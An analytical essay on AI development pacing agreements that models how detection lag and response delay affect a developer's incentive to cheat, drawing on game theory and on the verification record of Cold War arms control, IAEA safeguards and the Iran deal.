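# Detection Lag and the Payoff of Cheating on AI Safety Agreements

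## The cheater's choice and the two tests of an agreement

Competing AI developers, or the states behind them, may agree to slow or limit development. Such an agreement lasts only if each party would rather keep it than break it in secret. That preference depends heavily on timing, because a violator gains ground until the others find out and respond, and most of what it stands to lose comes afterwards. Detection lag is the time from the start of a violation until the other parties know of it.

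### The timeline of a violation

In a hypothetical example, two developers, A and B, have equally capable models. They agree to pace, which means developing at an agreed speed below the maximum so that safety work can keep up. They set that speed at half the maximum. On 1 January, B starts training a new model at full speed in an undeclared data centre, while keeping its public releases on the agreed schedule. A learns of this on 1 July from an engineer who has left B. A's managers check the story and move chips and staff back to development. By 1 September, A is also racing, which means developing at maximum speed.

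In a training run, a developer passes a very large body of data through a model, usually on thousands of chips at once, and adjusts the model's internal numbers until it performs well. Scher and Thiergart (2024) explain in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that agreements often limit training because the size of a run is sometimes a proxy for the risk from the resulting model, and because the chips come through a narrow supply chain that outsiders can monitor.

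In the example the detection lag, D, is six months. The response delay, ℓ, is the time from A's knowledge to the moment its response takes effect, here two months. Over those eight months B did eight months of full-speed work where the agreement allowed four. The surplus is B's head start, and with g for the agreed pace as a fraction of full speed it comes to

head start = (1 − g)(D + ℓ) = (1 − 0.5)(6 + 2) = 4 months of full-speed development.

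The core of the formula comes from *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026). In their model, safety research and the firms that pace both advance at speed g, so a firm that races unseen at full speed, 1, for a lag L builds a lead of L(1 − g). The model assumes that the rival reacts as soon as it learns of the cheating. If the rival takes a further time ℓ to react, the cheater spends L + ℓ at full speed.

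A given detection delay helps a cheater more under a stricter agreement. The same eight months would have given B an eight-month head start under a complete pause (g = 0), but less than one month under a mild slowdown to 90% of full speed. So, other things equal, a pause needs faster detection than a slowdown.

How much capability a month of full-speed development adds depends on when the month falls. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models the stretch from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every domain. In his scenario, this takes 18 months at full speed, with about 15 months for the first half of the progress and about three for the second, because better models speed up the research. Four months of cheating would therefore add far more capability late in that stretch than early in it.

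A head start also does not automatically give the cheater a capability lead, which is how far one developer's best model is ahead of another's. If B had begun six months behind A, its four-month head start would have left it two months behind on 1 September.

Whether A responded in time depends on the response window, W, which is the time after a violation starts within which a response still denies the violator a decisive gain. Suppose a head start of six months would be decisive. If the agreement limits development to half speed, B needs twelve months of cheating to build that lead, so W is twelve months and A responded with four months to spare. If the agreement requires a complete pause, W shrinks to six months and A would have been two months late. What counts as decisive is a judgement about the world and can't be calculated from these figures. Gan, for example, draws the line where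 a lagging party overtakes a leader that has stopped, but he grants that his model of capabilities does not by itself show that the leader would then lose its strategic position.

### Four outcomes

B's choice on 1 January depends on how it values four possible outcomes:

- T, a successful breakout: B advances in secret and no response comes in time.
- C, mutual compliance: both sides keep to the agreement.
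- R, an open race: both sides develop at full speed.
- S, complying while the rival advances.

(Textbooks of game theory often use R for the reward of mutual cooperation. Here it stands for the race.)

The usual assumption is that T is worth more than C, C more than R, and R more than S. Gan's game shows how this ordering could arise. Each payoff is the value of what a country holds at the end, multiplied by the chance that no catastrophe destroys it, minus the cost of development. Gan puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% if neither country advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do, and he values control over the outcome at four times survival alone. A country that breaks out gets all the control at a moderate risk. Two compliant countries share control at a low risk, while two racing countries share it at a high risk and with higher development costs. With his other inputs, the payoffs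 are 3.2 for T, 2.5 for C, 1.0 for R and 0.6 for S. Gan calls these values illustrative and says he has no evidence to guide the values he assigns to survival and control.

Given this ordering and no monitoring, B does better by advancing, whether A complies or advances. If A complies, B gets T instead of C, and if A advances, B gets R instead of S. The same holds for A, so both race, although both would prefer mutual compliance. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied that label to the AI companies' position.

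This ordering is an assumption that a party may not share. A government convinced that even a lone secret advance would probably end in catastrophe might rank C above T, and would then have no temptation to cheat. A government that expects to win the race and sees little danger in it might rank R above C, and no amount of monitoring will keep it in an agreement.

### The two tests

The timeliness test is the condition

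D + ℓ < W.

A response must take effect before the window closes. This idea comes from nuclear arms control, where officials have called verification adequate if it would reveal a significant violation early enough for the other side to respond and deny the violator the benefit.

The incentive test is the condition that cheating has a lower expected payoff than complying. Let p be the chance that A catches B in time, meaning early enough for the response to take effect within the window. If A does so, B ends up in the open race and gets R. If not, B gets T. Then:

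1. Complying pays C, and cheating pays pR + (1 − p)T on average.
2. Complying pays at least as well if C ≥ pR + (1 − p)T, that is, if p(T − R) ≥ T − C.
3. So p must be at least (T − C)/(T − R).

At that value of p, B is indifferent between cheating and complying, and at any higher value B expects to do worse by cheating. The numerator is what B gains over complying if a breakout succeeds, and the denominator is the difference between B's payoff if A misses the breakout and its payoff if A catches it. The required p therefore falls when compliance is worth more to B or when the race is worse for it.

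S does not appear in the formula, but the threat behind the formula depends on it. Once A has found the violation, it can restart or keep waiting. B will fear discovery only if restarting is better for A, which means R must be above S, as it is in the ordering.

Suppose, for illustration, that T = 16, C = 10 and R = 4. The required chance is (16 − 10)/(16 − 4) = 0.5. At that chance, a cheater expects half of 16 plus half of 4, which is 10, the same as it would get by complying.

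Monitors need a much higher monthly chance of finding a violation to reach 50% over a short window than over a long one. If that monthly chance is a constant q, their chance of finding the violation within n months is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. The table gives the q they need if the response is immediate. The last column gives the q needed for the stricter aim of catching nine violations in ten.

| Response window | Monthly chance for p = 50% | Monthly chance for p = 90% |
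|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 5.6% | 17.5% |
| 6 months | 10.9% | 31.9% |
| 2 months | 29.3% | 68.4% |

Response delay raises the detection rate the monitors need, because they must detect cheating within W − ℓ. With A's two-month delay, they need a 6.7% chance of detection each month instead of 5.6% for the twelve-month window, and 15.9% instead of 10.9% for the six-month window. No monitoring is good enough for the two-month window, since even detection on the first day comes too late.

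An agreement can pass the incentive test and still fail the timeliness test by a wide margin. With Gan's payoffs, a detection chance of only about 32% within 12 months is enough to leave a rational cheater with nothing to gain. Monitoring that weak takes about 31 months on average to detect a violation. If someone cheats anyway, because they misjudge the odds or value a breakout more than those payoffs imply, they succeed about 68% of the time. How much that matters depends on how bad one successful breakout would be. A government that thinks it could not recover from one would presumably want something closer to the last column of the table, even if breakouts are unprofitable on average.

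Detection can also be fast but too unlikely to deter cheating. Suppose inspectors miss six violations in ten but find the rest within two months, well inside a twelve-month window. Then p is only 0.4, and with the illustrative payoffs cheating is worth 11.2, compared with 10 for complying.

The cheater may also lose too little even when it is discovered in time. The derivation assumes that the response returns B to the race it would have faced without an agreement, but B may well keep its head start, as the cheating firm does in Fudenberg and Koh's model. If the position after discovery were worth 9 to B instead of 4, p would have to reach 86% to deter B. If it were worth more than 10, B would cheat even if it were certain to be discovered in time. Gan makes the general point that a country that secretly advances can end up better off than if it had complied, even when monitoring reveals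 the advance.

### The calls for pacing in 2026

In the second half of 2026, people inside the AI companies began to ask for agreements of this kind. On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published an open letter asking the US government to help countries work together on the technology and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). They wanted the means to slow down if necessary, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

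Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that companies must slow how fast they improve their AI models, though without halting training. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators with employee-like access inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and then coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. He calls the embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment to pace. They shorten D in the timeline. Fudenberg and Koh reach the same view from their model, in which rivals see a firm's progress only when it deploys an AI model, so anyone who reveals internal progress earlier makes cheating less attractive.

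Elon Musk, who endorsed the call, said research itself was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. If pacing works this way in practice, internal progress can continue without deployment, and a rival's releases reveal very little about whether it is pacing.

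By the end of November, Amodei had turned the idea into legislative proposals. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that they included a possible waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to develop its successors. A six-month detection lag would be longer than that waiting period.

It is far from clear that anyone can check such restraint, especially across borders. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) addresses the common criticism that states would have too strong an incentive to defect to gain an advantage in the race. It argues that verification would probably make an agreement more stable, because a defector would find it harder to build a large lead.

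The parties would also need to agree on how to measure speed, since g is undefined without such a measure. According to thezvi's *AI #196*, OpenAI offered one in November: the rate at which its models get better at predicting text during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training.

Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that most of the verification methods they surveyed would need years of research and development before they could be used. Inspectors could start counting chips in data centres immediately if governments let them in. But a state that wanted to cheat could spread a large run over many small sites, so inspectors might have to watch even fairly small data centres.

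## How arms control defined adequate verification, and how late violations were found

Cold War negotiators also had to worry about what a rival might hide at unmonitored sites. From 1969 the United States and the Soviet Union bargained over long-range missiles and bombers in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). Neither would let the other's inspectors onto its territory, so both relied on satellites, radar and listening posts, known in the treaties as national technical means. No official could honestly promise the US Senate that this equipment would catch every hidden missile, so officials had to define how much detection was enough.

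### From "adequate" to "effective"

In the 1970s the US standard for arms control treaties was "adequate" verification. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, the government considered a treaty adequately verifiable if it was highly confident it would see evidence of a militarily significant violation early enough to respond and cancel out the danger. *Verification* (Krass, 1985), a book for the Stockholm peace institute SIPRI, quotes the definition used under Presidents Nixon, Ford and Carter, which covered Soviet cheating that "would pose a significant military risk or affect the strategic balance". Congress put "adequate verification" into law in 1977, after the Senate found "adequate" less ambiguous than "effective", the word the House of Representatives had suggested.

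Specialists avoided the word "verifiability" because it implied a certainty that nobody could provide. Instead, they rated their confidence in a treaty's verification on a five-level scale from high to very low (Congressional Research Service, 1982).

The Reagan administration thought the standard was too weak. Its officials believed that the Soviet Union would break treaty provisions even when it gained no military advantage, and that the United States would suffer politically if it ignored these violations. They adopted the standard of "effective" verification, using the word the Senate had rejected. Under this standard, the United States should also be able to detect lesser violations that might call for a political response. Eugene Rostow, Reagan's first arms control director, wanted treaties that left fewer ambiguous situations to argue about.

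In practice, the change to "effective" verification was smaller than it sounded. In 1988 Paul Nitze, a veteran negotiator, defended the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty before the Senate. The treaty banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Hafemeister's *Presidential Report to the Congress* quotes Nitze's definition of effective verification from a Senate report. If the other side exceeded the limits in any militarily significant way, the United States would find out "in time to respond effectively and thereby deny the other side the benefit". Apart from the last few words, this repeats the SALT definition. The Congressional Research Service also found the two standards quite similar once officials had to testify for a treaty, and Krass had already dismissed the word "effective" as "little more than a semantic and symbolic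 device".

Secretary of State James Baker repeated Nitze's definition at the 1992 hearings on START, the treaty that cut long-range nuclear forces, and added that verification should also reveal "patterns of marginal violations" that posed no immediate risk. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978) had already warned that incremental violations could alter the military balance.

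A pacing agreement would have the same weakness. Suppose developer B, which is allowed to run at half speed, creeps up to 60%. It gains only 1.2 months of full-speed development a year, and the gain in any single quarter looks insignificant. After five years, it has the six-month head start that the earlier example treated as decisive.

### What counts as significant

Nitze's definition has three conditions: the violation must be significant, the other side must detect it soon enough, and a response must be able to undo the gain. Detection lag measures the second condition, and response delay measures the third. The first is a judgement about which violations matter, and officials seldom quantify it.

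The Joint Chiefs of Staff declined to say how many secretly deployed missiles would be militarily significant under START, and said instead that Moscow had little military incentive to cheat. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence criticised this in *Capability of the United States to Monitor Compliance With the Start Treaty* (1992). It wanted the Chiefs to name types and levels of significant cheating, preferably before the intelligence agencies published the cheating scenarios they considered feasible. That seems right, since a government that chooses its threshold afterwards can always set it just above whatever it cannot detect. The Director of Central Intelligence could neither confirm nor refute the Soviet figures for missiles in storage, and ruled out only a programme to hide several hundred or more.

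What people consider significant also depends on what they think nuclear weapons are for. Nitze himself argued in 1979, as a critic of the second SALT treaty, that if only a threat to the minimum deterrent counts as significant, then none of the treaty's limits were significant. Krass found more generally that people who believed a secure ability to retaliate was enough could tolerate a good deal of cheating, while those who saw political value in small advantages could not.

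What counts as adequate verification also depends on how much the parties already have. In 1984, Frank von Hippel and Barbara Levi proposed ending the production of fissile material, the plutonium or highly enriched uranium at the core of a nuclear weapon. They considered verification adequate if it would probably detect secret production exceeding a tenth of the US stockpile over ten years. Such monitoring might miss a tonne of plutonium a year. Krass points out that one per cent of the US stockpile was enough for at least 1,000 weapons, and asks how any government could explain such a tolerance to the public. For countries without nuclear weapons, inspectors treat 8 kilograms of plutonium, a 125th of a tonne, as significant. Both thresholds are defensible, because another thousand warheads may change little between two countries that each have tens of thousands, while a first bomb completely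 changes a country's position.

Harold Brown, Carter's Secretary of Defense, argued that cheaters faced what he called a double bind. Cheating small enough to escape notice would be too small to matter, and cheating large enough to matter would be detected in time. The argument works if arsenals are already so large that only a big effort could upset the balance, and if big efforts are hard to hide.

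Nitze applied the same reasoning to the INF Treaty in a December 1987 address, a copy of which is in the file for the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988). He admitted that the Soviets might be able to hide some missiles. But he argued that they could not test them, train troops to use them or maintain the bases without the United States noticing, and that without these activities the missiles would not amount to a significant force. He also told senators that such a force would become less reliable over time, according to a press report, *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented*.

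The Congressional Research Service notes that calling a treaty verifiable does not mean that the United States could or would respond to a particular violation. Many analysts in the 1970s and 1980s expected it to lack either the weapons or the will to respond, and argued that the treaties were therefore bad deals no matter how closely it monitored compliance.

### The inspectors' version, with numbers

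The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) put figures on this. Its inspectors check nuclear plants in countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons, most of them under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. They look for diversion, the removal of nuclear material from peaceful use. The agency's *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022) defines three quantities.

A significant quantity is roughly the amount of material from which a country might be able to make one nuclear explosive. It is 8 kilograms for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the explosion. Conversion time is the time a country would need to turn the material into finished metal parts for a weapon. The timeliness goal is the time within which inspectors should detect the diversion of one significant quantity.

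| Material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials as pure compounds, such as oxides | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

Inspectors can check raw uranium less often because it needs long processing before it can be used in a bomb. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the rule behind the table, which is that detection time should correspond approximately to conversion time. The conversion times are deliberately pessimistic, based on the assumption that the country already has every facility it needs, has tested its processes with substitute materials, and has built and tested the non-nuclear parts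 of the device. The IAEA accepts longer detection times where it has concluded that a country has no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

Even so, the goals fail the timeliness test for the most dangerous material. A country that takes plutonium metal the day after a monthly inspection has about 30 days before the next one, and needs only 7 to 10 to convert the metal into weapon parts. The rule also leaves no time to respond. If detection takes as long as conversion, the other parties learn of the diversion just as the parts are ready, and only then can they start deliberating. The time they have left is however long the country still needs to assemble a weapon and to make more than one.

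An AI agreement would need its own version of conversion time, presumably the length of a hidden training run.

### Buying time in the Iran deal

The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran used "breakout time" in a narrower sense than a successful secret advance. They meant the time Iran would need to produce enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb if it decided to go ahead. Before the deal, US officials estimated this at two to three months, and they wanted at least a year.

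The deal cut Iran's installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from about 19,000 to about 6,000. Iran agreed to keep no more than 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium, down from roughly 10,000, and to enrich no further than 3.67%. Inspectors could visit the main enrichment plant daily. In terms of the timeliness test, the response window W for a dash at the known plants grew to twelve months, while the detection lag there shrank to days or weeks. That left perhaps eleven months for diplomacy, sanctions or an attack.

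A government that cannot find cheating faster can therefore sometimes slow the cheater down by limiting the stocks and equipment from which a violation would start. But the one-year figure did not cover a secret plant with its own supply of uranium. To guard against one, the deal relied on monitoring Iran's uranium mines and centrifuge workshops, and on a procedure meant to settle disputes over access to suspicious sites within 24 days. The one-year figure also held only while the limits did. The United States left the deal in 2018, Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019, and by 2024 US officials put breakout time at one or two weeks.

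### Five violations

The table sets out five well-known cases. The start dates are approximate, and for Natanz it is open to argument what the violation was.

| Case | Began | Others knew | Public charge | Gain | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krasnoyarsk radar, Soviet Union | Around the start of 1982 | Mid-1983 | January 1984 | A radar that never worked | US pressure in arms talks; Soviet admission in 1989, then dismantling |
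| Soviet biological weapons | 1975, when the ban took effect | Suspicion in 1979–80, inside evidence in 1989 | Questions in 1980, accusation in 1984 | A very large weapons programme | Private protests; an agreement on visits in 1992 that later broke down |
| Iraq's secret enrichment | Early 1980s | Mid-1991 for most of it | July 1991 | Enrichment plants, but no bomb | Dismantling and sanctions under UN orders, after a war |
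| Natanz, Iran | Plant from about 2000, undeclared uranium from 1991 | 2002–03 | August 2002; IAEA finding in 2005 | Enrichment skills and a plant that Iran kept | A temporary halt, UN sanctions from 2006, the 2015 deal |
| 9M729 missile, Russia | Flight tests from about 2008 | After 2010 | July 2014 | A deployed missile | Talks, then US withdrawal in 2019 |

The Krasnoyarsk radar broke the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which required early-warning radars to stand on the edge of a country and face outwards. This one stood some 465 miles from the nearest border and faced inwards across Siberia. Dewey (1987), in the Heritage Foundation paper *The Verification Issue*, says construction of the huge radar went unnoticed for about 18 months because US intelligence did not know to look there. The start date in the table is estimated by counting back those 18 months from the radar's discovery.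 The United States still found the radar years before it could have worked, and Hafemeister judges that it had no military significance for shooting down American missiles.

The Soviet biological weapons programme took far longer to detect. The convention that banned such weapons had no inspections, and laboratories look much alike from above. An anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk in 1979 made the US government suspicious, but Western governments learned how large the programme was only in 1989, when a senior scientist defected. Three years later, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence was still deeply concerned that the programme might be continuing, perhaps against the wishes of Russia's civilian leaders.

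The IAEA inspected the sites that Iraq had declared, while Iraqi scientists enriched uranium in other buildings, some of them at the same research centre. Western governments knew that Iraq was buying suspicious equipment, but they missed its main enrichment method until after the Gulf War of 1991. In August 1990 Iraq had also begun a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from reactor fuel under IAEA safeguards, which it planned to do between inspections. The war, rather than any monitoring, interrupted that work.

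In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz, though American intelligence had probably been watching the site already. Iran argued that its agreement at the time required it to declare a new plant only 180 days before bringing in nuclear material. It had a weaker defense for not telling the IAEA about the uranium it had imported in 1991 and the centrifuges it had tested. The detection lag for the uranium was about 12 years.

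The last case is the 9M729, a Russian cruise missile that the United States says can fly farther than the INF Treaty allowed. Russia denied this throughout. Dan Coats, the US Director of National Intelligence, said in 2018 that Russia had tested the missile over long distances from a fixed launcher, which the treaty permitted for some missiles, and over short distances from a mobile one. Each set of tests could look legal by itself. The treaty's inspections had ended in May 2001, ten years after the two sides destroyed the last of their declared missiles. The Foreign Service Journal (2020) attributes the treaty's vulnerability to the lack of inspections. Nitze had counted on flight tests to expose a hidden force. As far as outsiders can tell, tests did expose the 9M729, but only after Russia had been running them for some years.

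The response to this missile was much slower than its detection. The United States raised the matter with Russia in 2013 and accused it publicly a year later. It called a meeting of the treaty's commission in October 2016, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2017). By February 2017 the press was reporting that Russia had begun to deploy the missile. An "integrated response" of diplomatic, military and economic measures followed in December 2017, according to the report's 2018 edition. The United States left the treaty in August 2019, about eight years after it became aware of a problem, and Russia kept the missile.

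Part of the reason is that leaving a treaty also frees the violator. Several analysts warned that suspending arms control agreements would remove all constraints on Russia's nuclear forces. One speaker at a hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives argued that violations of the INF Treaty are easier to expose and reverse inside the treaty than outside it. The Krasnoyarsk radar stood for six years after its discovery before the Soviet Union admitted the violation. Both violations left the United States a long time to respond, and the delays did it little harm, because a half-built radar is useless and one more type of missile adds little to an arsenal of thousands of warheads.

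### What a handful of cases can show

All five violations took more than a year to detect, so in the example of developers A and B, each would have been found after the twelve-month window had closed. The five are not a representative sample, though. They are famous because they were serious and were eventually discovered. The list cannot include violations that nobody has discovered, so the true lags may be longer. It also omits violations that monitoring deterred and minor ones that inspectors found quickly.

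Many violations were minor. Hafemeister describes six that the US government listed under the INF Treaty. Soviet officials made mistakes in their declared data, left two missiles at a base where they no longer belonged, and for ten days in March 1990 refused to let inspectors X-ray missiles leaving a factory. The two sides resolved these issues, and none was militarily significant. Meanwhile, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles. Even in 1985, when the Reagan administration was accusing Moscow of cheating, Lieutenant General John Chain testified that the Soviet Union had complied with the large majority of its treaties, according to the Los Angeles Times' *To Catch a Treaty Cheater*.

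In early 1990, however, East Germany announced that it was scrapping its SS-23 missiles, a type that the same treaty obliged the Soviet Union to eliminate. The United States had not known that East Germany had any. The Soviet Union had transferred 72 of them to three allies and had not declared them. It said the transfers took place before the treaty took effect. American negotiators had not asked about such arrangements, partly because they did not want to discuss the missiles that West Germany held under joint control with the United States. The treaty's inspections were the most intrusive that the two countries had agreed to up to then, but they did not reveal the SS-23s because inspectors visited only the sites the treaty specified.

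Governments also make false accusations. In 1987 President Reagan charged the Soviet Union with a "likely" violation of the 1974 treaty that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. His agencies had split three to three over the evidence. His successor withdrew the charge in 1990, after measurements at the Soviet test site and a better correction for the local geology. Hafemeister, who led the State Department's technical work on nuclear testing in 1987, believes politics shaped the finding. After such a mistake, a government may well wait for stronger evidence before making another accusation, which adds to the detection lag.

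The cases show that a determined state can hide a large programme for a decade, and that exposure may come from a defector or a war. We can't use them to estimate p, the chance of catching a cheater in time, because nobody knows how many attempts there were. Experts also disagreed about how high p should be. Krass asks whether a treaty needs a 90% chance of detection, as a cautious inspector might want, or whether 30% would be enough to deter cheating, and says there is no objective answer. (Gan's payoffs require about 32%.) Krass also argues that game theory needs so many simplifications that it is "hopelessly inadequate" for real verification problems. That goes too far, since a simple model can still show which quantities matter, but his criticism is a fair warning against trusting the numbers such a model produces.

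### Critics from both sides

Some critics thought the standard excused cheating. Dewey argued that it rested on four false assumptions: that the mere possibility of detection would deter violations, that cheating would be irrational because both sides needed the treaties, that secret gains would be insignificant, and that being able to observe was much the same as being able to catch a cheater. The Soviet Union had built a forbidden radar and a forbidden missile, the SS-25, and had faced almost no political or military penalty, while Western trade and credit continued. Dewey cites a 1961 article by the strategist Fred Iklé on what comes after detection.

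Krass thought the greater danger came from demands for certainty. He borrows a division of American opinion into three schools. The "substantive" school cares about violations that change the military balance. The "legalistic" school cares about all violations, since a government that tolerates small ones may lose credibility on large ones. The "metaphysical" school starts from suspicion, which Krass illustrates with a maxim from the analyst Amrom Katz: "We have never found anything that the Soviets have successfully hidden." The maxim is true by definition, so no evidence could count against it. Monitors can in principle prove that a violation took place, but never the absence of violations.

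One senator told Harold Brown that the word "adequately" bothered him, and asked how Brown's wife would feel if he told her he was "adequately faithful". Brown replied that in both cases it would depend on the alternative. Krass likewise argues that governments rule out a ban on chemical weapons or on all nuclear tests if they sign only what they can verify without ambiguity. He adds that by leaving two treaties on nuclear explosions unratified, the Senate had also forgone an exchange of geological and seismic data that would have made later treaties easier to verify.

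On the evidence above, Dewey was right that penalties were weak and slow, but his case for calling the Krasnoyarsk radar a significant gain was weaker. The biological weapons programme is the strongest counterexample to the substantive school because it was both large and hidden, a combination that Brown's double bind rules out. Brown's argument held for missile silos and large radars but failed for an activity that fits inside ordinary-looking buildings.

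Confidence in the standard also depended more on politics than its wording suggests. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence accepted START in 1992 with known gaps, largely because the Soviet Union had collapsed and its successors seemed neither able nor inclined to cheat on a large scale. It said the gaps would have caused much more concern if the Soviet Union had remained united and aggressive. Countries that trust each other can therefore accept a long detection lag, but the developers or states that most need a binding agreement are unlikely to have that trust.

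### When inspection is itself a threat

Governments often can't get the access they would need to detect violations faster. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman offer an explanation in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). Two rivals could avoid the expense of an arms race by agreeing on whatever outcome it would have produced, yet such agreements are rare. Coe and Vaynman argue that monitoring has to make a state's arming visible enough to assure the other side that it complies, but the same visibility can expose the state to attack or help its rival gain an advantage.

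A deal is possible only if each state can accept enough transparency to assure the other side without endangering itself. Otherwise, both may want an agreement and still be unable to reach one. Coe and Vaynman find evidence of this problem in Iraq's weapons programmes after the Gulf War, the great powers' competition between the world wars, and the Cold War. By their count, these arms races account for almost 40% of all arming worldwide over the past two centuries.

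American officials made the same calculation about their own secrets. In his 1987 address, Nitze said that only inspections anywhere and at any time, with no right of refusal, would offer hope of guaranteeing that the Soviets had hidden no missiles, but that giving Soviet inspectors the same right on American territory was not in the interest of the United States. Under START, American negotiators dropped their demand for continuous monitoring of Soviet factories for solid rocket motors in return for concessions on the B-1 and B-2 bombers. The chief negotiator conceded that this left less confidence that Russia was not producing or storing extra mobile missiles. The bomber trade supports Coe and Vaynman less strongly than Nitze's remark does, because the United States may have wanted military flexibility as much as secrecy.

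Their argument applies to detection lag. When the response window is shorter, monitors must work faster and see more, so a rises. A shorter window does not make a state safer to inspect, so s does not change. Other things equal, agreements on fast-moving technologies should therefore be harder to reach than those on slow ones, unless someone finds ways to check compliance that reveal little else.

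### What carries over to AI

Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) applies the nuclear record to AI development that relies on thousands of specialised chips. It examines how verification worked, how well it performed and the politics around it in three types of nuclear agreement. Baker cautiously concludes that, with certain preparations, the foreseeable problems of verifying an AI agreement would be no worse than those that nuclear negotiators managed. One preparation is to develop affordable and secure ways for inspectors to check chips without learning the owner's secrets, which would raise s in Coe and Vaynman's terms. The other is to set up an incomplete verification system early, with powers and precedents that let governments close its gaps quickly once they have the political will.

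The comparison seems to work best for hardware, because inspectors can count chips much as they account for uranium. Brown's double bind would then partly hold, since a bigger violation needs more chips and electricity, though spreading a training run over many small sites would weaken the bind.

Other parts of the arms control approach apply poorly to AI. Twenty-five kilograms of uranium-235 will be as significant in ten years as today, but the number of chips needed for a given capability falls as developers improve their methods, so a fixed threshold would go out of date. A missile force needs flight tests that satellites and radars can observe, whereas a developer can test a model indoors. The superpowers each had thousands of warheads, so they could discover a violation years late and come to little harm. Baker's finding that nuclear negotiators managed their problems partly reflects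 how much time they had. It isn't clear that a developer who has paused would have any similar protection against a rival who has not.

Governments have also been slow to close gaps in nuclear verification. After the discoveries in Iraq in 1991, the IAEA's member states took until 1997 to approve the Additional Protocol, which gave inspectors wider access to undeclared sites, and each country then had to decide whether to accept it. Iran signed in 2003, after the exposure of Natanz, and stopped applying the protocol in 2006.

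## Models of two firms that discover cheating late

In the incentive test, chance determines whether A catches B in time. The arms control cases suggest another possibility, in which the other side finds out late. In the simplest model of this, A is certain to discover the cheating D months after B begins.

### Cheating in a repeated game

In a repeated game, the same parties face the same choice every period, say every month. While both comply, each gets C a month. A cheater gets T a month for D months, until the other side finds out. After that, both race permanently, and each gets R a month.

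A payoff next month usually counts for less than the same payoff today, and the discount factor δ measures how much less. A payoff a year away keeps 78% of its value at a monthly δ of 0.98, but only 28% at 0.9. A developer may discount steeply because its investors want returns soon, or because it expects someone to win the race before long.

1. Complying for ever is worth C/(1 − δ).
2. Cheating is worth T(1 − δ^D)/(1 − δ) before discovery plus δ^D × R/(1 − δ) after it.
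3. So complying pays at least as well if C ≥ (1 − δ^D)T + δ^D × R, that is, if δ^D is at least (T − C)/(T − R).

This is the same incentive test with δ^D in place of p, since a late punishment deters a cheater less, much as an uncertain one does. With the earlier illustrative payoffs (T = 16, C = 10 and R = 4), the threshold is 0.5, so the test holds for D up to about 34 months if δ is 0.98, but only 6.6 months if δ is 0.9. If A needs another ℓ months to respond, D + ℓ replaces D, so a two-month response delay lowers these limits to about 32 and 4.6 months.

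An uncertain lag is a little easier to tolerate than a fixed one with the same average, because early discoveries hurt the cheater more than late ones help it. At a δ of 0.98, a constant 2% chance of discovery each month is just enough to deter cheating, though discovery takes 49 months on average. News of the cheating may also reach different parties at different times. They can then wait to respond until the longest possible lag has passed and everyone must know, a method that *Games with Delays. A Frankenstein Approach* (2015) credits to Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers. But the cheater profits for that whole period, however early the first party finds out.

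In this kind of model, patience can offset almost any delay in detecting cheating. *Applications of Repeated Games in Wireless Networks* (2015), a survey for engineers, states the general result that if players are patient enough, even a small loss in every future round outweighs any finite gain from one round of cheating.

That optimism depends on the assumption, also used in the incentive test, that the cheater's advantage ends on discovery. If the cheater keeps its head start and R is 9 instead of 4, which puts the threshold at 86%, the longest tolerable lag drops from 34 months to 7.6, or from 6.6 months to 1.5 for the less patient developer. With R above 10, no lag is short enough to deter cheating, and patience makes cheating more attractive because a patient cheater cares more about a permanent lead.

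### From price cartels to the AI race

The idea comes from the economics of cartels. Firms that agree to keep prices high can each win customers from the others by secretly cutting prices. Stigler (1964) argued in *Theory of Oligopoly* that policing such an agreement is a problem of information. A firm that loses sales may not know whether a partner cheated or it just had a bad year.

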